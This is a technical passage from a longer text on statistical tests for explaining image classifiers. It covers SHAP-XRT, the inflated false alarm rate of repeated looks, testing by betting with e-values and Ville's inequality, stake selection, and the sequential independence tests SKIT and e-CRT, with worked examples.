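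However, the guarantee is weak in this experiment because the proof of FDR control requires independent drops, and boxes in one photograph share the same original score. For independent photographs with at most N boxes each, the proven bound is Nα. With 222 boxes on 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so the bound is at least 5 × 0.2 = 1, which an FDR can never exceed. The support for the 72 selections therefore comes from the simulations.

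The filler can also cause misleading results. In a photograph of an airship, the test selected a patch of empty sky because the generative model had painted something unrealistic there. This lowered the probability of "airship" from 0.970 to 0.811, whereas painting over the airship itself lowered it to 0.052. An auditor who looks at the painted-over images can discard such a result. Moving the automatically chosen boxes by one pixel in each direction also changed the results. On average, about 75% of the boxes selected in either of two runs were selected in both.

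### SHAP-XRT and Shapley values

Many practitioners explain a prediction with Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. These values come without a false alarm rate, so it is unclear which of the four features a doctor should regard as important.

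For an input x with n features and a subset C of them, let X̃_C be the input that keeps x's own values in C and fills in the rest with random draws given those values. The classifier's output F lies between 0 and 1. Adding feature j to C changes the average output by

γ_{j,C} = E[F(X̃_{C∪{j}}) − F(X̃_C)]

and the Shapley value φ_j is a weighted average of these changes over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets that leave out j. A subset of size |C| has weight 1 / (n × number of such subsets of that size), so every size counts equally.

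SHAP-XRT tests one subset at a time. Its null hypothesis is

H₀: F(X̃_{C∪{j}}) and F(X̃_C) have the same distribution

For example, C might be blood pressure and weight, and j might be age. The procedure draws L inputs that keep C and j, and computes a statistic of their outputs, such as the mean. It then does the same K times with inputs that keep only C, and applies the usual p-value formula. Under the null hypothesis, all K + 1 statistics come from the same distribution, so the proof by ranks applies again. If C contains every feature except j, the inputs that keep C and j have no features left to fill in, and the procedure reduces to the randomization test of Burns and colleagues.

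The connection with Shapley values is easiest to see when L = 1. Let U be one output with feature j kept, and V one without it. A redraw counts against the feature when V ≥ U. Since both outputs lie between 0 and 1, the indicator of this event (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) is never more than 1 − (U − V). Taking averages gives P(V ≥ U) ≤ 1 − γ_{j,C}, and inserting this into the p-value formula gives

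E[p] ≤ 1 − (K/(K + 1)) γ_{j,C}

A large positive contribution therefore guarantees a small expected p-value. Teneggi and colleagues also prove that for negative contributions the expected p-value is at least (1 + Kγ²_{j,C})/(K + 1). For large K and α = 0.05, the expected p-value is below α if the contribution exceeds 0.95, and above α if the contribution is less than about −0.22. Between these values, the bounds don't determine whether the expected p-value is above or below α.

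They combine the tests for all subsets by doubling the weighted average of the p-values. This gives a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that feature j has no effect with any subset, and its expected value is at most 2(1 − Kφ_j/(K + 1)). This bound is 0.05 or lower only if the Shapley value is at least 0.975. The patient's four values are all far below this, so they alone do not justify calling any of the four features important.

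The test is one-sided and detects only features that raise the output, so it does not support Teneggi and colleagues' conclusion that a feature with a Shapley value near −1 does not contribute to the output. Such a feature lowers the output a great deal, and running the test on 1 − F would detect this effect.

They tried the method on a network that labels blood smears as positive if they contain at least one trophozoite, a cell infected with malaria parasites. The features were the four quadrants of the image, so each quadrant had eight tests, one for each subset of the other three. When only one quadrant contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was close to 1 and all eight tests rejected. When two quadrants contained infected cells, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of them, four tests rejected when the other infected quadrant was hidden, and the remaining four did not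 reject. The bound on the combined p-value was 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is uninformative even though the quadrant affects the prediction.

This experiment illustrates the algebra better than it does the error control. Teneggi and colleagues filled the hidden quadrants with an average over the training images instead of random draws conditioned on the visible quadrants. The output is therefore the same on every redraw, so the p-value can only be 1/(K + 1) if the quadrant raises the output, or 1 if it doesn't.

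### Limits of the fixed-sample tests

All of these explanations use pixels, regions or other input features, so painting over a zebra's flank leaves the same ambiguity as highlighting it in a saliency map. Teneggi and Sulam object that it is unclear how to extend such tests to concepts. They add that learning to fill in images with more than 100,000 pixels may take a lot of computing power, whereas a sampler for about twenty concept scores needs only a modest amount.

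Redraws also require a lot of computation. In the largest comparison that Candès and colleagues could manage, with 400 observations and 600 variables, the conditional randomization test needed up to 10,000 redraws per variable and about three years of serial computing. Knockoffs, a related method that makes one artificial copy of every variable, took about six hours but had somewhat less power. For a classifier, each redraw requires a run of the classifier and usually of a generative model too. SHAP-XRT multiplies these runs by the number of subsets. With 20 features instead of four, there are 524,288 subsets per feature, or about 52 million runs at K = 99 and L = 1. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) makes a related criticism of the tests of this period, most of which handle only one feature when users often want to test a group.

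The auditor must also fix the sample size in advance. Suppose a test at α = 0.05 fails to reject, and the auditor collects a fresh batch of photographs and tests again. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and it grows with each further batch. The auditor therefore has no valid way to extend a test whose sample was too small, and choosing a larger sample than necessary wastes computation. A later, sequential version of the conditional randomization test removes this restriction.

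Finally, redraws make p-values even less suitable for ranking concepts. With K = 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so every concept with a strong enough effect gets that value, as stripes did in the example. More redraws only lower this minimum. In SHAP-XRT with the mean as the statistic, the p-value approaches 1/(K + 1) as L grows whenever the feature raises the average output, whether by 0.4 or by 0.0001.

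## Testing by betting and e-values (1939–2022)

Testing one fresh batch after another inflates the false alarm rate, as the previous section showed. Checking the p-value repeatedly as the photographs come in, and stopping as soon as it falls to 0.05, inflates it too. In a standard two-sided test of whether normally distributed data with known variance have a mean of zero, the false alarm rate is 5% with one look, 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Ten tests on separate batches would give 40%. The rate rises more slowly with repeated looks because they share much of their data, but an auditor who can keep looking forever is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

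Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, used a permutation test of independence to show the problem with repeated testing. They generated pairs of unrelated normal variables and ran the test at 12 sample sizes from 50 to 600. When they drew new data for each sample size, the false alarm rate stayed within the chosen level. When they instead added to the same data and retested at each size, the share of runs with at least one false alarm rose above that level.

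One remedy is to divide α among the looks, for example by allotting α/(n(n + 1)) to the nth look, since these amounts add up to α. At α = 0.05, rejecting at the first look then requires a p-value of at most 0.025, and rejecting at the tenth requires one of at most 0.00045. This restores the guarantee but greatly reduces power. With 2,500 random permutations, the number that Podkopaev and colleagues used in one comparison, no p-value can be smaller than 1/2501, so at α = 0.05 the test could not reject from the eleventh look on.

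### Wealth in a fair game

The betting tests mentioned in the first section avoid this problem. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, describe such a test as a game in which a forecaster claims that the null hypothesis is true and a sceptic, the bettor, wagers against the claim. Wealth starts at K₀ = 1. (K with a subscript is wealth here, not the number of redraws in the previous section.) Round t has three steps:

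1. The bettor chooses a payoff rule, which turns each possible result of the round into a number κ_t between −1 and 1. The rule must be fair: if the null hypothesis is true, the payoff must average zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
2. The bettor chooses a stake λ_t between 0 and 1, the fraction of current wealth to wager.
3. The auditor looks at the round's data, and the wealth becomes K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + λ_t κ_t).

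In a simple example, each round compares one photograph with grass and one without. The payoff is +1 if the photograph with grass has the higher zebra score and −1 if it has the lower one. If the zebra score is independent of grass and there are no ties, both results are equally likely, so the game is fair. Detecting subtler kinds of dependence requires more elaborate payoffs, but everything below holds for any fair payoff.

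With a stake of 0.5, two rounds of this game lead to a wealth of 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25. Under the null hypothesis each result has probability 1/4, and the average is exactly 1. The same is true in general. When the data of round t arrive, K_{t−1} and λ_t are already fixed, so only the payoff is still random:

E[K_t | past] = K_{t−1}(1 + λ_t E[κ_t | past]) = K_{t−1}(1 + λ_t × 0) = K_{t−1}

Expected wealth therefore stays at 1 after any number of rounds. A process with this property is called a martingale. The size of the stake doesn't matter here because it multiplies an expected payoff of zero, so the bettor may base it on all earlier rounds but must choose it before seeing the current round's data. Otherwise the bettor could bet only on winning rounds and grow rich even if the null hypothesis were true.

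### Ville's inequality

If wealth is never negative and averages 1, it can't often be large. Ville's inequality makes this precise for all rounds at once. Under the null hypothesis,

P(K_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

To prove it, suppose the bettor quits on first reaching 1/α. Quitting is the same as staking zero in every later round, which the rules allow, so expected wealth after n rounds is still 1. In the runs that reached 1/α by round n, wealth is now at least 1/α. In all other runs it is at least 0, because the bettor can't lose more than everything. It follows that

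1 ≥ (1/α) × P(wealth reached 1/α by round n)

and the probability on the right is at most α. Since this is true for every n, it is also true if the game has no time limit.

This is why a threshold of 1/α, or 20 for α = 0.05, keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. The tester can check the wealth after every photograph, stop early, or pause and collect more photographs later. Finding the threshold also requires no permutations, whereas a typical kernel permutation test recomputes its statistic 200 to 1,000 times, according to Shekhar and Ramdas.

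### From Ville to Shafer

Jean Ville proved the inequality in his 1939 doctoral thesis, but betting took decades to become a common way to build tests. Sequential testing started separately with Abraham Wald, who published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The test compares one fully specified null hypothesis with one fully specified alternative. After each observation, the user multiplies a running product by the observation's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the null, and stops when the product is high enough or low enough. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In 1968 Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins described "tests of power one", which stop only to reject the null and are certain to do so eventually if it is false.

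Wald's running total is also a bettor's wealth. Suppose the null hypothesis gives wins and losses a probability of 0.5 each, and the alternative gives wins a probability of 0.8. A win then multiplies the total by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a loss multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A bettor who always stakes 0.6 of their wealth on a win at even odds has their wealth multiplied by the same factors, 1 + 0.6 and 1 − 0.6. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2020) shows that the connection is general, because every bet that is fair under a null hypothesis P has the form Q/P for some other distribution Q. Each bet therefore implies an alternative, even if the bettor has none in mind.

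Shafer wanted researchers to report, instead of a p-value, how much a bet against the null hypothesis earned. He suggested that multiplying the money at risk by 5 might merit attention, and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. He also thought people were less likely to over-interpret a successful bet, since everybody knows that unlikely bets sometimes win. But Shekhar and Ramdas pointed out that he explained how to choose the bets only in basic cases, such as testing one known distribution against another. An auditor doesn't know the distribution of zebra scores with or without dependence, and Shekhar and Ramdas built their tests for such problems.

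### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The bettor's wealth after a fixed number of rounds is an e-value, and so is the wealth whenever the auditor decides to stop. The highest wealth reached is not an e-value, because its expected value under the null hypothesis exceeds 1. An auditor who stops at a wealth of 8 must therefore report 8, even if the wealth was 15 a week earlier.

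Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang studied e-values systematically in a 2021 article, including how to combine them. An average of e-values is always an e-value, because its expected value is the average of their expected values and so is at most 1, however the e-values depend on each other. An average of p-values is not always a p-value, which is why SHAP-XRT had to double its average. Teneggi and Sulam later used e-values to test many concepts at once.

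E-values from successive experiments can be multiplied. If the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the first experiment showed, then so does the product. An auditor who gets an e-value of 4 from one collection of photographs can therefore test a new collection because the first result was promising. If the second e-value is 6, the product is 24, which is enough to reject at α = 0.05. Two e-values from the same photographs cannot always be multiplied. Suppose an e-value is 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so that its expected value is 1. Its square is 400 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, which has an expected value of 20. Multiplying p-values is not safe even for separate experiments, because the product of two independent p-values is 0.05 or less about 20% of the time under the null hypothesis.

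Shafer illustrates the difference between adding and multiplying scores with a scientist who tests 20 slightly different chemicals and gets a result at the 5% level only with the last one. If she stakes a fresh dollar on each test, she loses the first 19 and gets back $20 on the last, which equals the total she staked. This corresponds to the usual correction for 20 tests. But if the earlier experiments were promising and she reinvested her winnings, she may have real evidence, since 20 scores of 1.2 multiply to about 38.

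An e-value e can be converted into a p-value of 1/e, or 1 if that is smaller. This p-value is valid because 1/e is at most α only when e is at least 1/α, which happens with probability at most α. By Ville's inequality, one divided by the highest wealth so far is also a valid p-value, even under constant monitoring. Taking 1/p doesn't convert a p-value into an e-value, because the expected value of 1/p is infinite when p is evenly spread between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 therefore doesn't correspond to an e-value of 100. Shafer explains in betting terms that one could have multiplied one's money by 1/p only by knowing the result in advance.

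E-values have since spread to other problems. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses them to choose settings of trained AI systems, such as the confidence threshold below which an image classifier defers to a person. It uses the sequential form to reduce the amount of labelled data needed.

### The cost in power

An ordinary test at α = 0.05 can also be seen as a bet of 1 that pays 20 if the data fall in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. Shafer proves that for a single experiment no other kind of bet has more power at the same level. If another bet ends at 35, the 15 above the threshold of 20 don't affect the decision to reject, and if it ends at 8, all 8 are wasted. Paying exactly 20 in the first case and nothing in the second would leave money to reject in additional cases. But a bettor who has lost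 everything can't continue, whereas one who still has 8 only needs to multiply it by 2.5 to reach 20.

Suppose that in the zebra game the photograph with grass has the higher score in 80% of pairs. A fixed-sample test that rejects if at least 12 of 16 pairs are wins then has 80% power. A bettor who always stakes 0.6 of their wealth has only a 65% chance of reaching a wealth of 20 within 16 rounds. The false alarm rates are 3.8% for the fixed-sample test and 2.4% for the bettor. But the bettor may continue after round 16 and is then certain to reach 20 eventually, while the false alarm rate never rises above 4%. It stays below the permitted 5% because wealth usually jumps past 20 rather than hitting it exactly. For example, seven wins in a row take wealth from 1 to 26.8.

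In a simulation with 500 observations, Podkopaev and colleagues also found that the fixed-sample kernel test of independence had more power than their betting test. They recommend the fixed-sample test to anyone who has limited data, cannot get more and has enough computing power. With two million observations, however, the fixed-sample test's permutations take extremely long, and a betting test may need only the first 200 observations if the dependence is strong.

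For a fixed data set, they also tried running the bets on many random orderings of the data and averaging the final wealths. Averaging is valid because each final wealth is an e-value, and it makes the result depend less on the order. Compared with a single ordering, averaging increased power for moderately difficult problems and slightly reduced it for the easiest and hardest ones.

### How much to stake

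The stake doesn't affect the false alarm rate, but it has a large effect on power. Suppose the bettor wins each round with probability p and always stakes λ. After many rounds, the logarithm of wealth grows per round by about

G(λ) = p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ)

The derivative p/(1 + λ) − (1 − p)/(1 − λ) is zero at λ = 2p − 1, so that is the best stake. If p = 0.8, the best stake is 0.6, and G = 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, wealth reaches 20 after about 3.0/0.193 ≈ 16 rounds. If p = 0.6, the best stake is 0.2, G is 0.020, and wealth takes about 150 rounds to reach 20.

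Now suppose p = 0.6 but the bettor stakes 0.5. A typical run of 150 rounds has 90 wins and 60 losses. A stake of 0.2 would give a final wealth of 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20, but a stake of 0.5 gives 1.5⁹⁰ × 0.5⁶⁰ ≈ 0.006. The bettor loses almost everything even though the null hypothesis is false and every bet was favourable. Some runs reach 20 through early luck, but fewer than half do, however long the test continues.

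| Share of rounds won | Best stake | Rounds to reach 20 with the best stake | Rounds to reach 20 with a stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | about 600 | wealth shrinks |
| 60% | 0.2 | about 150 | wealth shrinks |
| 70% | 0.4 | about 36 | about 39 |
| 80% | 0.6 | about 16 | about 16 |

For small advantages, the number of rounds is roughly 2 ln(1/α)/(2p − 1)², so halving the advantage quadruples the number of rounds. Ranking concepts by rejection time, as Teneggi and Sulam propose, therefore spreads weak concepts much further apart than strong ones.

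The bettor maximizes the logarithm of wealth because expected wealth can grow even as typical wealth shrinks. With p = 0.6 and a stake of 0.5, for example, expected wealth grows by 10% per round, but only because a few extremely lucky runs pull up the average. Expected wealth grows fastest with a stake of 1, where a single loss ends the game. This bettor reaches 20 only by winning the first five rounds, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In 1956, John Kelly justified using the logarithm by pointing out that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

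### Stakes that adapt

An auditor doesn't know p, so they can't calculate the best stake in advance. One solution is to use the average wealth of several bettors, each with a different fixed stake, for the test. This is an average of e-values, so the guarantee still holds. With J bettors, the average is always at least 1/J of the best bettor's wealth.

For example, suppose three bettors with stakes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 each start with a third of the money. If p = 0.8, their average wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 rounds, compared with 16 rounds for the best single stake. If p = 0.6, only the bettor with the stake of 0.2 typically makes money, so the average takes about 203 rounds to reach 20, compared with 150 for that stake alone. Podkopaev and colleagues used 19 stakes from 0.05 to 0.95 on two simulated streams of dependent data, and the average wealth closely followed that of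 the best constant stake. The user still has to choose the grid of stakes.

Another solution is to learn the stake as the test proceeds. The online Newton step, which Ashok Cutkosky and Francesco Orabona adapted to betting in 2018, starts with λ₁ = 0 and a₀ = 1 and makes three calculations after each round:

u_t = κ_t / (1 + λ_t κ_t)

a_t = a_{t−1} + u_t²

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + (2 / (2 − ln 3)) × u_t / a_t

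If the new stake is below 0 or above 1/2, the bettor uses 0 or 1/2, respectively. The constant 2/(2 − ln 3) is about 2.22. Podkopaev and colleagues, like Shekhar and Ramdas, print the formulas with minus signs in the first and third lines, which is correct when wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ_t κ_t. Here the factor is 1 + λ_t κ_t, which requires the signs shown.

The number u_t is the derivative of ln(1 + λκ_t) at the stake just used, so it measures how much a slightly larger stake would have increased the last round's growth. It is positive after a win, which raises the stake, and a loss lowers the stake. The sum a_t makes these changes smaller as evidence accumulates.

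Suppose the first four rounds are win, win, loss, win, with payoffs of +1 or −1. The first stake is 0, so wealth stays at 1. With u₁ = 1 and a₁ = 2, the formula gives a next stake of 1.11, which the upper limit reduces to 0.5. The second win raises wealth to 1.5 and leaves the stake at 0.5. The loss then halves wealth to 0.75. With u₃ = −2 and a₃ = 6.44, the formula would lower the stake by 0.69, so the lower limit sets it to 0. The bettor therefore gains nothing from the fourth win, but the stake then rises to 0.30. The stake changes less in later rounds because a_t grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

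With the limit of 1/2, the bettor can't lose more than half their wealth in a single round. The last row of the table shows that the limit reduces the bettor's gains very little even when the best stake is 0.6. Shekhar and Ramdas also allow negative stakes down to −1/2, which are bets that the payoff will be negative.

They also state a lower bound on the wealth that this method produces, whatever the sequence of payoffs:

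K_n ≥ exp(n m²/8 − ln n)

where m is the average payoff over n rounds. Wealth therefore grows exponentially if the average payoff stays away from zero, although the bettor starts out knowing nothing about it. As a forecast of the rejection time the bound is very pessimistic. With p = 0.6 the average payoff is 0.2, and the bound guarantees a wealth of 20 only after about 2,100 rounds, compared with 150 for the best constant stake.

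Podkopaev and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, which sets the stake by dividing the sum of all payoffs so far by the sum of their squares and keeping the result between 0 and 0.9. The sum of squares starts at 1 to avoid dividing by zero. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the rule gives a stake of 20/101, or about 0.198, close to the best stake of 0.2.

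## Sequential tests of independence (2021–2026)

The game in the previous section paid +1 whenever the photograph with grass had the higher zebra score. That payoff works only for a yes-or-no concept, and it detects dependence only when grass tends to raise the score. Concept scores are continuous, and an output can depend on them in other ways, for example by varying more when there is a lot of grass. From 2021 on, statisticians designed payoffs that are fair whenever two quantities are independent and profitable under almost any kind of dependence.

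### Fair payoffs from symmetry

Shekhar and Ramdas start with a simpler problem, testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. For example, X could be the zebra score of a photograph with grass, and Y the score of a photograph without grass. In each round, the auditor draws one X and one Y, applies a function g learned from earlier rounds to both, and bets that g(X) is larger than g(Y).

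If the null hypothesis is true, X and Y are exchangeable, so (X, Y) has the same distribution as (Y, X). Let D = g(X) − g(Y), and let ρ be any odd function with values between −1 and 1, where "odd" means that ρ(−d) = −ρ(d). Exchanging X and Y turns D into −D but leaves all probabilities the same, so D and −D have the same distribution. Therefore

E[ρ(D)] = E[ρ(−D)] = −E[ρ(D)]

and since only zero equals its own negative, the payoff ρ(D) averages zero. The argument also holds given everything that happened in earlier rounds, because g was fixed before the new data arrived.

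A common choice for ρ is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(d) = (e^d − e^−d)/(e^d + e^−d). It turns a difference of 0.5 into a payoff of 0.46 and a difference of 5 into one of 0.9999, so g can be almost any function, including a trained classifier with unbounded output. ρ must be odd, because a rule that paid D in full when it was positive but charged only half when it was negative would make money under the null hypothesis.

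Shekhar and Ramdas point out that X and Y need not be independent and can share a common source, as long as swapping them does not change their joint distribution under the null hypothesis.

### Kernels, MMD and the witness function

To make money when the null hypothesis is false, g should be high where X is more common and low where Y is more common. One can learn such a function with a kernel, which measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel for two numbers is

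k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2γ²))

The similarity of two numbers equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width γ. With γ = 0.3, two scores that differ by 0.1 have a similarity of 0.946, and two that differ by 0.6 have a similarity of 0.135.

The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function μ_P(s) = E[k(s, X)], the average similarity between a point s and random draws X from P. (It has nothing to do with the classifier's embedding h.) The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions P and Q:

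MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The MMD is large when points from the same distribution are more similar to each other than to points from the other distribution.

The witness function shows where the two distributions differ:

g*(s) = (μ_P(s) − μ_Q(s)) / MMD(P, Q)

The witness function has the largest gap between its average under P and its average under Q of all functions of the same size built from the kernel, and this gap equals the MMD. The auditor doesn't know P and Q, so they replace the expectations with averages over earlier data. Suppose the only earlier photograph with grass had a zebra score of 0.8, and the only one without grass had 0.2. For a new photograph with a zebra score of 0.9, the numerator is 0.946 − 0.066 = 0.880. For one with a score of 0.3, it is 0.249 − 0.946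 = −0.697.

### Swapping pairs

Podkopaev and colleagues used the witness function to test independence. Let x be a photograph's grass score and y its zebra score. The two samples to compare are now real pairs (x, y) and artificial pairs, in which x and y come from different photographs. If the scores are independent, both kinds of pair have the same distribution. The test, known as SKIT, repeats these steps:

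1. Take two new photographs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂).
2. Swap their zebra scores to get the artificial pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁).
3. Evaluate all four pairs with a witness function g learned only from earlier photographs, and compute the payoff κ = ½[g(x₁, y₁) + g(x₂, y₂) − g(x₁, y₂) − g(x₂, y₁)].
4. Update the wealth, add both photographs to the earlier data, and learn g and the stake again.

The similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their grass scores multiplied by the similarity of their zebra scores. With n earlier photographs, the numerator of g(x, y) is therefore

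(1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) k(y, yᵢ) − [(1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ)] × [(1/n) Σ k(y, yᵢ)]

Dividing it by the estimated MMD keeps the payoff between −1 and 1.

If the scores are independent, this game is fair by symmetry, because exchanging y₁ and y₂ reverses the sign of κ without changing any probabilities. The auditor doesn't need to know how grass scores or zebra scores are distributed.

As an example of one round, suppose there are only two earlier photographs. One scores 0.2 for both grass and zebra, and the other scores 0.8 for both. The formula then simplifies to g(x, y) = u(x)u(y)/1.729, where u(s) = k(s, 0.8) − k(s, 0.2) is the numerator from the previous example. The two new photographs have scores of (0.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.3).

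| Pair | Grass score | Zebra score | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.355 |
| Real | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.355 |
| Swapped | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.281 |
| Swapped | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.448 |

The payoff is ½(0.355 + 0.355 + 0.281 + 0.448) ≈ 0.72, so a stake of 0.5 multiplies wealth by 1.36. If the photograph with more grass had received the lower zebra score, the same four numbers would have given a payoff of −0.72 and multiplied wealth by 0.64. Under independence both outcomes are equally likely, so the average factor is 1.

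Because SKIT swaps scores only within a round, it can handle a population that changes over time. Suppose an auditor's photographs come first from zoos in winter and later from the savannah, so that grass scores and zebra scores both rise. A permutation test that shuffles the scores over the whole collection could falsely detect a dependence because of this shared trend. SKIT requires only that at most one of the two score distributions change between the two photographs of a round. Podkopaev and colleagues simulated two unrelated series that followed the same wave and found that the permutation test gave too many false alarms, while SKIT did not.

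They also applied a version of SKIT to five years of daily temperatures in London, Amsterdam, Zurich and Nice. Temperatures in all four cities follow the seasons, but the season hardly changes from one day to the next. Because they tested six pairs of cities, they raised the rejection threshold from 1/α to 6/α. The test found dependence between cities that are close together.

### Power and rejection time

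Podkopaev and colleagues prove that SKIT eventually rejects every false null hypothesis if the kernel is suitable and the photographs are independent draws from one population. Let m be the MMD between real and artificial pairs, which is also the average payoff of the ideal witness function. Let s be the average of that function's squared payoffs. In the long run, the logarithm of wealth grows per round by at least

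(m/4) × min(m/s, 1)

If m = 0.1 and the payoffs are as noisy as possible (s = 1), the guaranteed growth rate is 0.0025, and wealth takes about 1,200 rounds, or 2,400 photographs, to grow by a factor of 20. If the payoffs' variance is at most 0.09, the rate is 0.025, and 120 rounds are enough. The guarantee applies to long-run growth and leaves out the early rounds, when the test is still learning the witness function.

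They also derive an upper bound on how fast wealth can grow for a bettor who knows the ideal witness function and the population but can stake at most half their wealth. The two formulas imply that this bettor's growth rate is at most 5.3 times the rate guaranteed for SKIT, so learning everything from the data slows growth by at most a constant factor.

For the two-sample test, the theorem by Shekhar and Ramdas separates the false alarm rate from power. The false alarm rate stays at or below α however badly the auditor learns g. Power depends on regret, which is how much more the best single function would have earned, in hindsight, than the functions actually used. If the average regret per round stays below the distance between the two distributions, the test is certain to reject eventually. In many practical cases the expected rejection time is of the order

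σ² log(1/(αΔ)) / Δ²

where Δ is the distance and σ² is the largest variance that the payoff can have. A rejection time therefore reflects how noisy the payoffs are as well as how strong the dependence is, which matters if one uses it to rank concepts.

These results do not tell an auditor how many more photographs a sequential test needs than a fixed-sample test. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured this for a problem in computer security. They wanted to know whether a chip's electromagnetic signal depends on the numbers that the chip multiplies in a cryptographic computation, some of which come from a secret key. Instead of a kernel they used a trained classifier, which turns each recording into an estimated probability p that its label y is 1 and not 0. Their payoff is

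κ = (p₁ − p₂)(y₁ − y₂)

If the classifier scores two recordings 0.9 and 0.4, and only the first has the label 1, the payoff is 0.5. Swapping the labels makes the payoff −0.5, and if the labels are equal, it is 0.

On synthetic data, the betting test needed 1.68 to 2.00 times as many recordings as a fixed-sample randomization test with the same classifier and payoffs to detect a dependence in 80% of runs. For a linear signal, it needed 2,436 recordings and the fixed-sample test needed 1,218, but an auditor would have to know in advance that 1,218 was the right number. On real recordings with a clear signal, the betting test typically stopped after 62 to 316 recordings, out of a maximum of 4,096. These recordings all came from a single device, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to other data, and it certainly would not carry over to weak signals.

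### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, is not. With the linear kernel, SKIT's payoff is proportional to (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂) times the covariance of the earlier scores. If grass and zebra scores have so far tended to rise together, the test bets that the photograph with more grass will also have the higher zebra score.

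Suppose grass scores of −1, 0 and 1 are equally common and the zebra score is the square of the grass score. The grass score then determines the zebra score, but their covariance is zero. The product (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂) is 1 for a pair of photographs with grass scores of 0 and 1, and −1 for a pair with scores of 0 and −1. These two cases are equally likely and every other combination gives 0, so the game is fair even though the null hypothesis is false.

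The same happens whenever the MMD between real and artificial pairs is zero. Any function built from the kernel then has the same average for both kinds of pair, so the payoff averages zero whatever function the test has learned. Wealth behaves as it would under the null hypothesis, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever rejecting is at most α, even when the null is false and however many photographs the test uses.

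Podkopaev and colleagues demonstrated this with two coordinates of a random point on a sphere, which are uncorrelated but dependent. With a linear kernel, SKIT rejected independence in at most a fraction α of runs. With a Gaussian kernel, it detected the dependence, but its power fell as they raised the number of dimensions from 3 to 15, even with up to 20,000 observations per run. Concept scores have the same kind of dependence when embeddings of length 1 are spread evenly over all directions, but it would be much weaker with 768 dimensions.

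The width of a Gaussian kernel matters too, although every width gives a characteristic kernel. If the kernel is so wide that any two scores have a similarity of at least 0.99, the payoff can never exceed 0.01. A bettor who stakes half their wealth gains at most 0.5% per round and needs at least 600 rounds to reach a wealth of 20. If the kernel is too narrow, the new photographs have almost no similarity to any earlier one, and the payoffs are again close to zero. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between data points. For the temperatures, Podkopaev and colleagues computed this median from the first 20 days.

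### Betting on prediction errors

SKIT tests ordinary independence. In the table of 200 photographs in the first section, it would eventually detect that the zebra score depends on grass, even though grass adds nothing once the stripes are known. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) introduced e-CRT, a sequential version of the conditional randomization test, which tests whether an outcome Y is independent of a variable X given other variables Z.

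A model trained on earlier data predicts Y from X and Z. For each new observation, the user draws a substitute X̃ from the distribution of X given Z, without looking at Y. The user then computes the model's squared error twice, once with the real X and once with the substitute:

q = (prediction from X and Z − Y)²

q̃ = (prediction from X̃ and Z − Y)²

The payoff is +1 if the substitute gives the larger error, −1 if it gives the smaller one, and 0 if the errors are equal. After updating the wealth, the user updates the model with the new observation.

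Suppose Y is the zebra score, X the stripes score and Z the grass score. A new photograph has a zebra score of 0.90. The model predicts 0.85 from the photograph's real stripes score and 0.50 from a redrawn one. The squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.16, so the bettor wins the round because the real score gave the smaller error. If stripes were irrelevant given grass, the real and redrawn scores would be exchangeable even for someone who knew the zebra score, and each would be equally likely to give the smaller error. This is the same symmetry argument as before, applied to two scores that share a photograph. The game is fair even if the model predicts poorly, though the test then has less power.

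Fairness depends on the model-X assumption, because the substitutes must come from the true distribution. SKIT doesn't need this assumption, since it takes the substitute from the second photograph of each round. This works only because SKIT holds no other variable fixed.

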